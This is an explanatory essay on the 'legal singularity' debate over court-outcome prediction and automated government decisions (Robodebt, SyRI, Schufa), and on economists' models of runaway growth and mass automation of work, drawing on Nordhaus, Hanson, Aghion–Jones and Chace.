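Even where a court applies settled law, a statistical model gives only a probability. Alschner's *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?* (2023) calls this "soft" predictability, which lawyers already offer, and contrasts it with the "hard" predictability of fully specified law. Programmers can achieve hard predictability by writing a law as logical rules, as the Canadian government has tried in pilot projects, but this is laborious and often impossible because law is messy. Statistical models, which Aidid and Alarie prefer, can handle messy law but cannot deliver certainty. They also need data, and Alschner notes that legally relevant data, unlike traffic data, are often unavailable or incomplete. Aidid and Alarie acknowledge that their algorithms may lack relevant information.

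Successful prediction could make the shortage worse. Suppose 10,000 disputes of some kind arise each year and all go to court. Most are easy to predict, and some are hard.

| Disputes | Number | Model's accuracy | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 95% | 8,550 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| All | 10,000 | 91.5% | 9,150 |

Now suppose that both sides in the easy disputes come to trust the model and settle. Courts then hear only the 1,000 hard cases, on which the model is right 60 per cent of the time. The model is no worse than before, and its makers can still truthfully claim 91.5 per cent accuracy across all disputes. But a judge who relied on that figure would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy on the cases in court, because it includes the easy disputes that now settle.

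The number of new rulings has also fallen by nine-tenths, and the remaining rulings provide little information about easy cases. The model was wrong about 450 of the easy disputes, but these also settle, on terms that follow the mistaken predictions, so no court corrects the errors and they never appear in the data. If working life changes so that today's easy cases would be decided differently in ten years, there will be almost no new rulings with which to update the model.

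To some extent this already happens. The legal economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that clear cases tend to settle, so those that reach judgment are close, and each side wins about half of them if both have equal stakes. The worker-classification cases, which split almost evenly, fit that pattern. Alarie's models have probably always been trained on an unusual sample of disputes, and better prediction would make the sample even more unusual.

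If the two sides in hard disputes also trust the model, they may settle too, and then there would be almost no new rulings. A legal system could guard against this by hearing a random sample of easy disputes at public expense. Hearing 2 per cent of them would produce 180 rulings a year. About nine of those should go against the model, so twenty would be a warning. But some people would have to go through a trial just to provide data.

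Accuracy also becomes harder to interpret once judges consult the model. Markou points out that legal predictions are tested against answers that the legal system itself produces. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whatever an algorithm calls it, but a worker is legally an employee when a court finds so. If judges defer to the model's forecasts, the forecasts will become more accurate even if the model has learned nothing more about the law.

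### Predictability as a check on power

The American law professor Weber (2020) sets these practical doubts aside in *Will the "Legal Singularity" Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?* He grants that software will one day answer every legal question and asks what would then happen to the rule of law.

Weber distinguishes two reasons for wanting law to be predictable. Predictability lets people plan their affairs, an idea he traces to Thomas Hobbes, and it restrains the government, an idea he traces to John Locke. Officials who must publish intelligible rules and give reasons for what they do cannot easily act on a whim, and citizens can consent to the rules or fight them. The legal singularity serves the first purpose but could defeat the second. In Weber's thought experiment, the only way to find out what the law requires is to run a program, and nobody can see why it gives the answer it does.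 Someone who asked whether she may open a café in her garage might be told "no" within a second and could plan accordingly, but she would have no reasoning to dispute.

Weber's other concern is universality, the principle that law applies to everybody as members of one community. Data science treats each person as a unique collection of data points. Software could therefore reproduce the unequal treatment in its training data. Weber sees a deeper danger that universal rights might stop making sense in a legal system that no longer treats people as whole persons with something in common.

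Aidid and Alarie reply that the law Weber defends does not exist. There are so many statutes and precedents that citizens, jurors and even lawyers struggle to find out what the law is. Claims about the whole community have often depended on some members' silence. Ordinary law also already treats people differently, for example in taxation and the standards of care it requires. According to Blue J, they also argue that critics overlook how legal procedures and other institutions uphold the rule of law.

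Their reply on universality is somewhat persuasive. A duty to drive at a safe speed already requires more caution from a novice in fog than from an experienced driver in sunshine, and few people would call that unequal. But both drivers can read the same duty and argue about what it means, which they could not do if a program gave each of them a personal command.

The reply on predictability addresses only the Hobbesian half of Weber's argument. If people cannot find the law today, that is a reason to make it easier to find, but it does not justify giving up the right to demand reasons. Someone who cannot read the tax code can still exercise that right through a lawyer, although Aidid and Alarie's original complaint is that most people cannot afford one.

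### Engineered autopoiesis

Markou designed his argument of June 2026 to withstand these replies. He borrows from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described law as "autopoietic", or self-producing, a term from biology for how a cell makes its own parts. In Luhmann's theory, law comes from earlier law in a similar way. A judge relies on existing statutes and judgments, lawyers argue about what the new judgment means, and later judges follow, narrow or abandon it. This continual argument keeps rules in force and changes them.

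Markou uses "engineered autopoiesis" to mean a system that keeps the vocabulary of this process while software does the work. Officials would still issue decisions and speak of rules, facts and reasons. But designers would already have settled much of the outcome when they chose the data, set the thresholds and defined the exceptions.

Markou rejects the promise that computation will reduce discretion. He thinks it moves discretion to places that courts and voters find hard to reach, such as procurement contracts and a supplier's updates to its model. Suppose a benefits agency scores 100,000 claims for fraud risk and suspends payment on those above a threshold. A threshold of 80 stops 2,000 claims and a threshold of 70 stops 5,000, so whoever picks 70 instead of 80 has exercised discretion over 3,000 more claims. A claimant who appeals can argue that her own score is wrong, but she has no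 obvious way to challenge the threshold.

Even advisory predictions can have this effect, in his view. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. The score does not bind judges, but they are expected to explain why they depart from it, and if they follow it they can defend the sentence with statistics instead of legal reasons.

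Markou also objects to the speed of such a system. Luhmann distinguished expectations that people revise when events contradict them from expectations that they keep. A forecaster who predicted sunshine will change the forecast when it rains, but nobody revises the rule against theft because a thief has broken it. A program that continuously updates its commands treats rules like forecasts. Hearings, written reasons and appeals maintain such rules and give people a chance to change them, which takes time. Markou calls these delays "structured friction", and he thinks that law cannot exist without them.

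Markou concludes that the legal singularity would replace law with something else, so he thinks the book's replies do not address his argument. The building-blocks reply is aimed at people who believe that legal reasoning has some special ingredient, which Markou does not claim. The replies to Weber dispute whether today's law is predictable and universal, but Markou's argument does not depend on the answer. It concerns how people make and revise rules, so it would apply even to a perfectly accurate and transparent system.

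That protects the argument from advances in technology, but it also makes the argument hard to test, because no measurement could show when law had turned into something else. A reader who rejects Luhmann's theory has little reason to accept the conclusion. A defender of the legal singularity can also reply that the name of the new system does not matter, and ask whether people would be better off under it. Markou accepts that this question is worth debating and that real-time directives might even prove better on the merits.

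His claim about hidden discretion is more useful, because it needs no theory of law. Anyone can ask who chose a particular system's threshold and who has the power to change it. The same concern leads Markou to propose public scrutiny of such choices, a pause between detecting a breach and punishing it, and a right to review by a different system, because an appeal that runs the same model again is only "a loop".

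### Robodebt, SyRI and Schufa

Markou says that the problem he describes has already come up in recent decisions and inquiries in Australia, the Netherlands and the European Union. None of them concerned a system that predicts what courts will decide, so they are only an indirect test of the legal singularity.

Australia's Robodebt scheme searched for welfare overpayments between 2015 and 2019. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Benefits depended on actual income in each fortnight, so the method failed for people with irregular work. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then earned nothing and correctly claimed benefits in the second half, would seem to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefits. Recipients had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes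 with payslips that were years old.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved the settlement of a class action over the Robodebt scheme and recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

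Robodebt supports Markou's point about discretion, because the officials who chose to average incomes did more to decide the outcomes than anyone who later handled a case. It is weak evidence about legal prediction, because the scheme used simple arithmetic and the law was not especially uncertain. The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, and members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against such debts from 2017. Aidid and Alarie could fairly argue that a tool that told recipients their legal position would have spared many of them. However, the tribunal did not publish those early rulings, so a model trained on published cases would have missed them. Better prediction also would not have stopped the government, which went ahead despite having received correct legal advice.

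SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch system that let public bodies pool their records on people and flag those worth investigating for fraud. The government kept the risk model secret, partly because people might otherwise adapt their behaviour to it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but found SyRI too opaque to verify.

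SyRI predicted who might be breaking the rules, whereas Alarie's models predict how a court will apply them. Aidid and Alarie also want people to adapt their behaviour to the law, so a secret model would defeat their purpose. The judgment is still a warning to them, because the court made outside verification a condition of lawful use. The program in Weber's thought experiment would fail that test, and so might a legal model that its supplier protects as a trade secret.

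Schufa, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, Schufa disclosed the applicant's score and its general method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under EU data-protection law if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law permits such decisions only on limited grounds and with safeguards.

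The ruling bears on Aidid and Alarie's assurance that computational law can reduce uncertainty without replacing human judgment. The Court of Justice looked at how heavily the lender relied on the credit score in practice. By that standard, a tribunal that followed a model's forecast in nearly every case could not claim that the model only gave advice. The ruling concerned credit, however, and the EU's AI Act has separate rules for courts. A credit score also predicts what a person will do rather than what the law requires.

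## Economic growth that accelerates without limit

Economists usually use "singularity" to mean economic growth that keeps speeding up. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, and most economic models assume that such a rate will stay roughly constant. In a singularity of this kind, information technology becomes able to replace the inputs that limit production, above all human labour, and the growth rate then rises. William Nordhaus, whose model is the best known, sets the threshold at growth of 20 per cent a year, which doubles output in less than four years.

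Machines could bring this about by doing the work of production or by producing new ideas. Economists mostly model the two separately.

### Past jumps in the growth rate

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Robin Hanson divided human history into eras in which population or output doubled at roughly fixed intervals, with a sudden jump in the growth rate between eras.

| Era | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
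|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | three weeks to three months | 60 to 250 times |

The last row comes from dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60. Hanson's article gives "a week to a month", which is shorter than his ratios imply. If the change came as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, he expected the economy to be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth.

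He also tried to estimate when the next jump in growth would come. By his count, population doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era, and the industrial economy has doubled ten times so far, so another jump might already be overdue. From a comparison with the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, he estimated a date of around 2075.

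Two jumps are very little evidence for a pattern. The figures before farming are population estimates, while the later ones are mostly output estimates, and Hanson admitted that the argument gets more speculative the further back it goes. He also noted that world output grew steadily from 1950 to 2003, with no sign of recent acceleration. The historical record is good evidence that growth rates can jump, but it doesn't reliably indicate when the next jump would come or how large it would be.

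Hanson's account of what could cause one is stronger. He reasoned that no improvement confined to a single sector would be enough, because each sector is a small part of the economy. But wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, so a cheap replacement for workers in general would affect nearly everything. He expected engineers to create this replacement by copying human brains in software, which nobody has done, but his argument applies to any machines that are about as capable as people and cheap to copy.

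He pictured all tasks as a landscape and machines as a rising sea that covers the tasks they take over. For centuries the sea has covered low ground, and most people doing the remaining tasks have gained. Mass-produced cars, for example, raised the pay of car designers because more money depended on a good design. But if a great many human tasks lie at about the same height, a small further rise floods them all. Growth then jumps because factories can make machine workers faster than families can raise and educate human ones, because computers get cheaper faster than the economy grows, and because a bigger economy spends more on improving computers.

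So the forecast depends on whether there is such a plateau. A copied brain would produce one, since it would do most tasks about as well as its original, but current AI may not. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe its abilities as a "jagged frontier", Ethan Mollick's phrase, with large differences between scientific tasks. If abilities are that uneven, machines would take over tasks gradually, and growth might rise gradually or hardly at all.

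### Information capital and labour

Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel prize in 2018, circulated his model in 2015, revised it in January 2017 and published it in 2021. The revised version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), starts from a gap in the computer scientists' argument. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, but this need not speed up the whole economy, because "the economy does not run on bits alone". People also need food, energy and materials, so the effect on growth depends on how far computing can replace everything else.

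The model has two inputs. One is information capital, which improves rapidly. The other is labour, which stands in for every slow-growing input. Nordhaus writes the relation in general terms, and the standard formula for it is:

Y = [a(AK)^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is output.
- K is the amount of information capital, and A is how productive each unit of it is. AK is therefore effective capital, which grows if firms buy more computers or if the computers get better.
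- L is labour.
- a is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets capital's share of income at the start.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily information capital can replace labour.

When σ is exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and economists use Y = (AK)^a·L^(1−a) in its place.

When computing gets cheaper, spending on it rises relative to wages if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Suppose the price of computing falls by 1 per cent relative to wages. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 1.25 per cent more computing per worker, so they spend about 0.25 per cent more on it relative to wages. Each fall in price therefore gives the fast-improving input a larger share of the economy. With an elasticity of 0.8, firms use only about 0.8 per cent more, and their relative spending falls by about 0.2 per cent. Computing's share of the economy then shrinks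 even as computing improves, while labour takes a growing share of income and determines how fast the economy grows.

If markets are competitive, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is proportional to (AK/L)^r. With σ = 1.25, r is 0.2. If effective capital per worker grows by 10 per cent a year, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.1^0.2 a year, or about 1.9 per cent. For capital's share to go from 30 to 90 per cent, the ratio has to rise 21-fold, from 30:70 to 90:10. At that rate, this takes about 160 years.

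Output per worker grows at roughly capital's share times the growth of effective capital per worker, so the same calculation gives the growth rate.

| Years elapsed | σ = 0.8: capital's share (growth per worker) | σ = 1: capital's share (growth per worker) | σ = 1.25: capital's share (growth per worker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% (3.0%) | 30% (3.0%) | 30% (3.0%) |
| 50 | 12% (1.2%) | 30% (3.0%) | 53% (5.3%) |
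| 100 | 4% (0.4%) | 30% (3.0%) | 74% (7.4%) |
| 160 | 1% (0.1%) | 30% (3.0%) | 90% (9.0%) |

Growth dies out in the left-hand column, although computers improve as fast there as in the other two. With σ = 0.8 and these starting shares, the formula implies that even infinite information capital would raise output per worker only about 4.2-fold.

Growth in the right-hand column speeds up but can never pass 10 per cent, because the example fixes the growth of effective capital at that rate. Nordhaus's own simulation has no such cap. He also uses an elasticity of 1.25, but his 10 per cent is only the yearly improvement in each unit of capital. The amount of capital grows as well, because people save part of their output and invest it in more machines. Once capital earns nearly all income, output is almost proportional to AK, and its growth rate is roughly

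h + s·Y/K

where h is the 10 per cent improvement and s is the share of output that people save. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, itself rises by 10 per cent a year as the machines improve. If the second term adds 5 percentage points to growth in some year, it adds 10 about seven years later and 20 about seven years after that. In the simulation, growth went "off the charts after about 70 years", on a chart that stops at 200 per cent. Wages soared too, although they became a tiny share of income.

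Output in this model remains finite at every date, since the growth rate rises exponentially instead of becoming infinite at a definite time. The process requires no intelligence explosion, and the rate of technical improvement is constant. Growth accelerates only because the economy shifts towards the input that improves fastest. Nordhaus notes that with slower growth in capital the singularity arrives much later.

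### Nordhaus's tests

Signs of this kind of singularity should appear in economic statistics long before it happens. Nordhaus looked for them in US data.

He first examined consumer spending. If people spend a growing share of their money on whatever is getting cheaper fastest, the economy shifts towards its fastest-growing industries and average growth rises. Across 89 categories of spending since 1929, he found a slight shift the other way, which slowed growth by about 0.1 per cent a year. Even a strong shift in spending could not produce a singularity, because total growth could never exceed that of the fastest-growing industry. He then turned to production, for which he proposed six tests.

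| What the model predicts | US data | Result | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution is above 1 | Estimates for capital and labour are close to 1. Those for information capital and other inputs are above 1, though perhaps not for equipment since 2000 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity grows faster and faster | Growth peaked in the 1950s and has been slow since 1970, at 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | None |
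| Capital takes a rising share of income | Up about 0.2 percentage points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | None |
| Information capital becomes a rising share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property. The share of computers and related equipment fell in the latest period | Positive | More than 100 years away |
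| Productivity rises outside the IT industries because statistics miss improvements in IT | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative | None |

The last test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that productivity was exploding in Silicon Valley and nobody could measure it. If statisticians underestimate how much better computers have become, firms that use computers will seem to get more output from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no general sign of this.

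The dates come from his simulation, in which growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income passes 80 per cent. He extended the recent trends until they reached that level. Four tests were negative or ambiguous and two were weakly positive, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

The list of tests changed between versions. The list summarized in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes falling prices of capital goods and accelerating wages, neither of which had happened to the extent the model requires. The 2017 revision replaces these two with the elasticity and the hidden productivity gains. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the revision's six tests. The published article, Nordhaus (2021), kept all six and again concluded that the singularity was not near.

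Hanson instead took the results as a failure of the model and pointed out that other economic models of a singularity are possible. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the paper, he wrote that the best estimates contradict four of the model's six predictions and also put the elasticity between capital and labour below 1. But he praised Nordhaus for setting a good standard, and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fits the data better. Hanson's own scenario is hard to test in this way, since the statistics might give little warning of a sudden flood of the plateau.

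Participants in the forum discussion had doubts about the method. One objected that Nordhaus uses a small amount of short-term data and strong assumptions about how technology works. That participant still took slow productivity growth as evidence against an early singularity, and guessed that it implied a delay of at least 20 to 40 years.

The dates are also a problem because Nordhaus extended his trends in a straight line, while the model describes a self-reinforcing process. In the worked example with an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share initially rises by 0.4 percentage points a year, close to what he measured after 2000. The rise he measured could therefore be an early stage of the process. It could also have nothing to do with computers, since some economists attribute much of it to housing or measurement errors.

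The productivity test helps decide between these readings. In the model, capital's share and growth rise together for the same reason, as the table of elasticities shows. In the United States, capital's share rose after 2000 while productivity growth stayed low. This combination suggests something other than Nordhaus's mechanism was raising capital's share, and it is better evidence for his conclusion than either of his dates.

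### The same indicators in 2025 and 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, directed by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, now updates a set of such indicators every month. It kept three of Nordhaus's: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity and the hidden productivity gains because they are hard to measure regularly.

The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output as a test because the ratio should fall as a singularity approaches, since better machines eventually produce more per unit of capital. In the late stages of Nordhaus's formula, output per unit of capital does rise, by 10 per cent a year. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise because he measured capital by what it can do instead of by the number of machines, but even by that measure the ratio eventually levels off. One of his three negative results is therefore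 little evidence for or against a singularity.

With additions such as interest rates and energy use, the tracker has 12 indicators. These were its ratings on 1 July 2026.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; information-processing equipment as a share of equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; electricity generation |
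| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity; labour productivity; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along the whole supply chain; energy consumption |
| Contradictory evidence | None |

The two strong ratings, with none against, are weaker evidence of a singularity than they may sound. Stanford Digital Economy Lab rates each indicator by simulating how it might have moved after 2019 if it had fluctuated around its 2010 level as it did in earlier data. A value in the top 20 per cent of simulations counts as mild evidence, and one in the top 5 per cent as strong. An indicator that keeps rising at its old pace will therefore eventually earn a good rating, and both of the strong ones are continuing a long upward trend. Chance alone would put two or three of 12 indicators in the top fifth. Ratings can also differ between editions of the tracker. In another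 edition, the lab described real interest rates in the same words but rated them neutral.

The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". The overall picture is close to what Nordhaus found with data ending in 2015. Capital's share and the share of information capital are rising, while output and productivity show no break. But the share of information-processing equipment, which was falling when he wrote, has since recovered to its early-2000s level.

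AI already shows up in growth figures as spending. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been only 0.1 per cent without investment in data centres and information-processing technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). This is an accounting result, because building a data centre adds to gross domestic product (GDP) whether or not its computers ever make anyone more productive. It also leaves out what some of the money and labour would have produced elsewhere without the boom. Heavy investment is consistent with both the early stages of a singularity and a bubble.

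### Machines that produce ideas

In Nordhaus's model, technology improves at a fixed rate and machines contribute only to production. Growth can accelerate more sharply if machines also make technology improve faster.

Economists wrote explosive models of this kind before AI became a topic, and Nordhaus reviews one. Here A stands for the state of technology in general. Output is A times labour, and a fixed share of output pays for research. New ideas arrive at a rate of (research spending)^β. If β is above 1, doubling research spending more than doubles the flow of ideas, and growth tends to infinity. Nordhaus writes that economists did not take this possibility seriously. Productivity has not accelerated, and the model leaves out diminishing returns to research.

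Machine researchers could make growth explode even if ideas get harder to find. To see why, suppose that new ideas arrive at the rate

dA/dt = k·R·A^f

where R is the number of researchers, k is a constant, and f says how much existing knowledge helps. At f = 1, a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth. Take f = 0.5, at which they find it harder and harder to maintain the growth rate. If technology starts at 1 and grows by 3 per cent a year, growth slows to 1.7 per cent after 50 years.

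If the researchers are instead machines whose number rises in line with output, and therefore with A, the equation becomes dA/dt = k·A^1.5. The exponent is above 1, so there is a finite-time singularity. From the same start, growth reaches 12 per cent after 50 years, and the formula gives infinite technology after 67. Ideas are as hard to find as before, but better technology now leads to more researchers, whereas a richer human population does not automatically contain more scientists. If f is −0.5, however, the exponent is only 0.5, and growth slows even with machine researchers.

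In their 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguished two kinds of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date, as in Nordhaus's simulation. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a specific date, as in the example with f = 0.5. They found that automating production can lead to Type I and that automating research can lead to Type II.

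Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the infinite output of Type II is physically impossible, but that growth could still speed up a great deal.

### The tasks that are hardest to automate

Aghion, Jones and Jones also give the main argument against both kinds of explosion. Producing most things takes many tasks, and a machine that does some of them extremely well does not compensate for the ones it does poorly. Growth is then limited by the tasks that are essential and hard to improve.

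Suppose that a product takes ten hours of work, one hour for each of ten tasks. If machines do nine of the tasks instantly, a worker can make ten products in the time that one used to take. This tenfold gain happens only once. Improving the machines further adds nothing, because each product still takes an hour of the worker's time.

Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2026. According to Agrawal and colleagues, he calculated that infinite automation of all cognitive labour, which is about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50 per cent. If a third of all costs disappears, the same resources can make 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as much.

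The result depends heavily on how well tasks can replace one another. The 50 per cent figure corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5 in Nordhaus's formula. At 0.8, free cognitive labour would multiply output by five, and at 1 output would have no ceiling. An elasticity of 0.5 may be reasonable over a few years, when firms keep their present methods. Over decades, people redesign products and workplaces around whatever has become cheap, which makes substitution easier.

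The calculation also assumes that machines never take over physical work. Nordhaus illustrates the difference between partial and complete automation with pilots. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while going from one to none makes it infinite. In the same way, a bottleneck disappears once machines can do the last task. Growiec and Prettner argue that people and machines are complements only while some essential tasks need people. After full automation they become substitutes, and human labour no longer limits growth.

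Opponents of the singularity must therefore say which essential tasks will always need people. One answer is that new tasks for people will keep appearing. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model growth as a race in which machines take over old tasks while innovation creates new ones that people do better. Nordhaus replies that superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than anyone could invent them. Another answer is that people want a person to do some tasks, such as Nordhaus's examples of reading bedtime stories to children and selecting presidential candidates. Such tasks could keep many people in work, but they would hold back the growth of other industries only if those industries depended on them.

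Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of computer science, wrote in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but he expected them to bring only a "not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity. Nordhaus thinks these forecasts are inconsistent, because productivity growth would accelerate greatly if the first came true. The bottleneck argument can explain slow growth while machines do most things, but it is much weaker once they do everything.

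Energy and materials could limit growth however much work is automated. Nordhaus replies that the need for them can fall as fast as production grows. He estimates that the energy needed for a single computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. But computing is an unusually favourable case, because a calculation has no minimum weight, while a house or a meal does. Efficiency gains in computing are therefore weak evidence that similar gains are possible for physical goods.

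### Current estimates

Economists who study growth still disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about what AI will do to it.

| Source | Main assumption | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | AI changes some existing tasks and does not transform science | GDP at most 0.90% higher after ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti (2026) | Tasks are complements, and the slowest to improve hold back the rest | Output 4% above its earlier path after 20 years and 19% after 40 |
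| Wachter and Wachter (2026) | Firms' spending on AI reflects what it will earn | About 7% a year on average, with large risks |
| Jones (2024) | AI can replace people in innovation | Perhaps 10% a year, as a thought experiment |
| Growiec and Prettner (2026) | Machines do all work, with enough energy for them | Up to 20–30% a year |

Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Such estimates are low because they multiply two small numbers, the share of costs that AI affects and the fraction of those costs it saves. If AI affected tasks that make up 5 per cent of all costs, and cut the cost of those tasks by 15 per cent, the economy would gain 0.75 per cent. The gain would be much larger only if AI affected more tasks, saved more on each, or sped up the arrival of new ideas. Acemoglu left out the last possibility because he thought large advances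 of that kind were unlikely within ten years. His estimate therefore covers only the gains from automating existing work, and is not evidence against a singularity that comes through research.

Jones has become more cautious. In 2024 he used a growth rate of 10 per cent a year, without predicting it, to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for fast growth. In his model with Christopher Tonetti, which Agrawal and colleagues also summarize, growth eventually accelerates, but annual growth is only about 0.2 percentage points higher over the first 20 years and about 0.7 points higher over the next 20. If that is right, an economy could be heading towards a singularity for decades with little extra growth, and a tracker like Stanford's would need a very long time to detect it.

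Agrawal and colleagues take a position between the extremes. They expect AI to speed up research, but think experiments, clinical trials and human judgment will hold it back. They would call a rise in long-term growth from 2 to 4 per cent transformational. They also note that the heads of AI companies tend to side with the optimists, and that optimism helps those companies raise money.

Growiec and Prettner base their much higher range on the growth of computing capacity, which they put at a historical 20 to 30 per cent a year. If machines can do all the work, output can grow about as fast. This assumes no shortages of energy or other equipment, though they acknowledge that power supply, cooling and the limits of chip design could slow growth.

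In the 2025 GATE model from Epoch AI, a research institute, investment in computing power makes AI more capable, more capable AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. This feedback loop can produce very fast growth, but how fast depends on inputs that nobody has measured well, such as the amount of computing needed to automate all work. Users can change the assumptions and see the effect on growth, so GATE is more a tool for comparing scenarios than a forecast.

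*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) infers expected economic growth from spending on AI infrastructure, without predicting technology. It assumes that the few firms behind most of this spending are trying to maximize their value, and estimates the growth they must expect in order to spend so much. The result is long-term growth of about 7 per cent a year on average, with substantial risk. That average could reflect, for example, an 80 per cent chance of 2 per cent growth and a 20 per cent chance of 27 per cent. The method shows what investors seem to believe, and they could be wrong, as they have been in earlier booms. Unlike most forecasters, however, they are risking their own companies' money on their expectations.

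## An economy that no longer needs most workers

Calum Chace uses "economic singularity" for the point at which most people no longer have jobs because machines do almost all paid work better, faster and more cheaply than people. In *The Economic Singularity*, Chace (2016) expected automation to make most people unemployable within a few decades. Chace (2025) considers 2040 a reasonable guess for when it will happen. He thinks the dates that the big AI companies predict, some of them within this decade, are too early because human inertia slows automation.

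In this variant, the share of paid work for which people are still the better choice falls. That share cannot drop below zero, so the variant does not require anything to accelerate without limit. Runaway economic growth is possible as the share falls, but growth may also hardly change.

### From automated tasks to lost incomes

Most automation so far has replaced muscle power, and the workers it displaced moved to jobs that relied more on thinking and talking. Chace points out that machines now do that kind of work too, and that their abilities improve quickly while human abilities hardly improve. Unless machines reach some "silicon ceiling", he concludes, they will eventually do everything people do for money, and do it more cheaply.

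Economists usually answer that automation makes goods cheaper, so people have money left to spend on other things, which creates jobs. Chace accepts that this has happened so far for people, though not for horses. By his count, 22 million horses worked in the United States in 1915, and the country has two million horses today. He also accepts that the amount of work is not fixed. But he objects that the new jobs need not go to people. If machines can do a new job more cheaply from the start, extra demand leads to more machines.

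Unemployment therefore need not rise steadily. As long as there are some jobs that only people can do, Chace expects almost everyone to find one, although they will have to change jobs more and more often. Once machines can do the last of these jobs, he expects nearly everybody to lose work at about the same time, an event he calls the avalanche.

Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages, so an economy that doesn't need their work could be very rich and still leave them with nothing. Chace worries much more about this loss of income than about whether people can find meaning without jobs. He points out that aristocrats, children and comfortable pensioners manage it. In a 2024 Gallup survey of 128,000 people, only 20 per cent reported a meaningful connection to their work.

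The weakest part of the argument is the timing. In *On Economic Singularity*, a review of Chace's book, Hanson replied that people could have said for centuries that machines were improving exponentially and approaching human abilities. Exponential progress can displace workers at a constant, slow rate. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years, but each further 1 per cent of jobs takes twice as much computing to automate as the one before. Machines then take over 1 per cent of jobs every two years, and all jobs in two centuries.

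Hanson offered to bet $5,000 against $100 that machines would not have full human-level common sense within a decade. Those odds now look far too long because of language models, though people still disagree about what counts as common sense. His point about exponential progress still holds, because it depends on how difficult the remaining jobs are rather than how fast computers improve.

### Comparative advantage and new tasks

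The standard reply to Chace comes from the theory of trade. Even if machines are better at everything, total output can be higher when people do the work at which their disadvantage is smallest. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 20 contracts or plan 10 lessons, and a person can draft one contract or plan two lessons. If the person plans two lessons, the system saves 12 minutes, enough to draft four contracts. The person could have drafted only one in the hour, so there is useful work for both.

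But this doesn't guarantee a good wage. Nobody would pay more for the person's hour than for 12 minutes of the AI system's time. The person can earn at most $10 an hour if the system costs $50 an hour, and at most $1 if it costs $5.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) builds a model of the economy on this limit. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, which does not. If some bottleneck work were left to people alone, it would eventually hold back everything else, so it would be worthwhile to use computing power for that work too. Contrary to the simple trade argument, machines therefore do not specialize and leave the rest to people. People may keep some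 supplementary work, but their pay cannot exceed the cost of having a machine do it.

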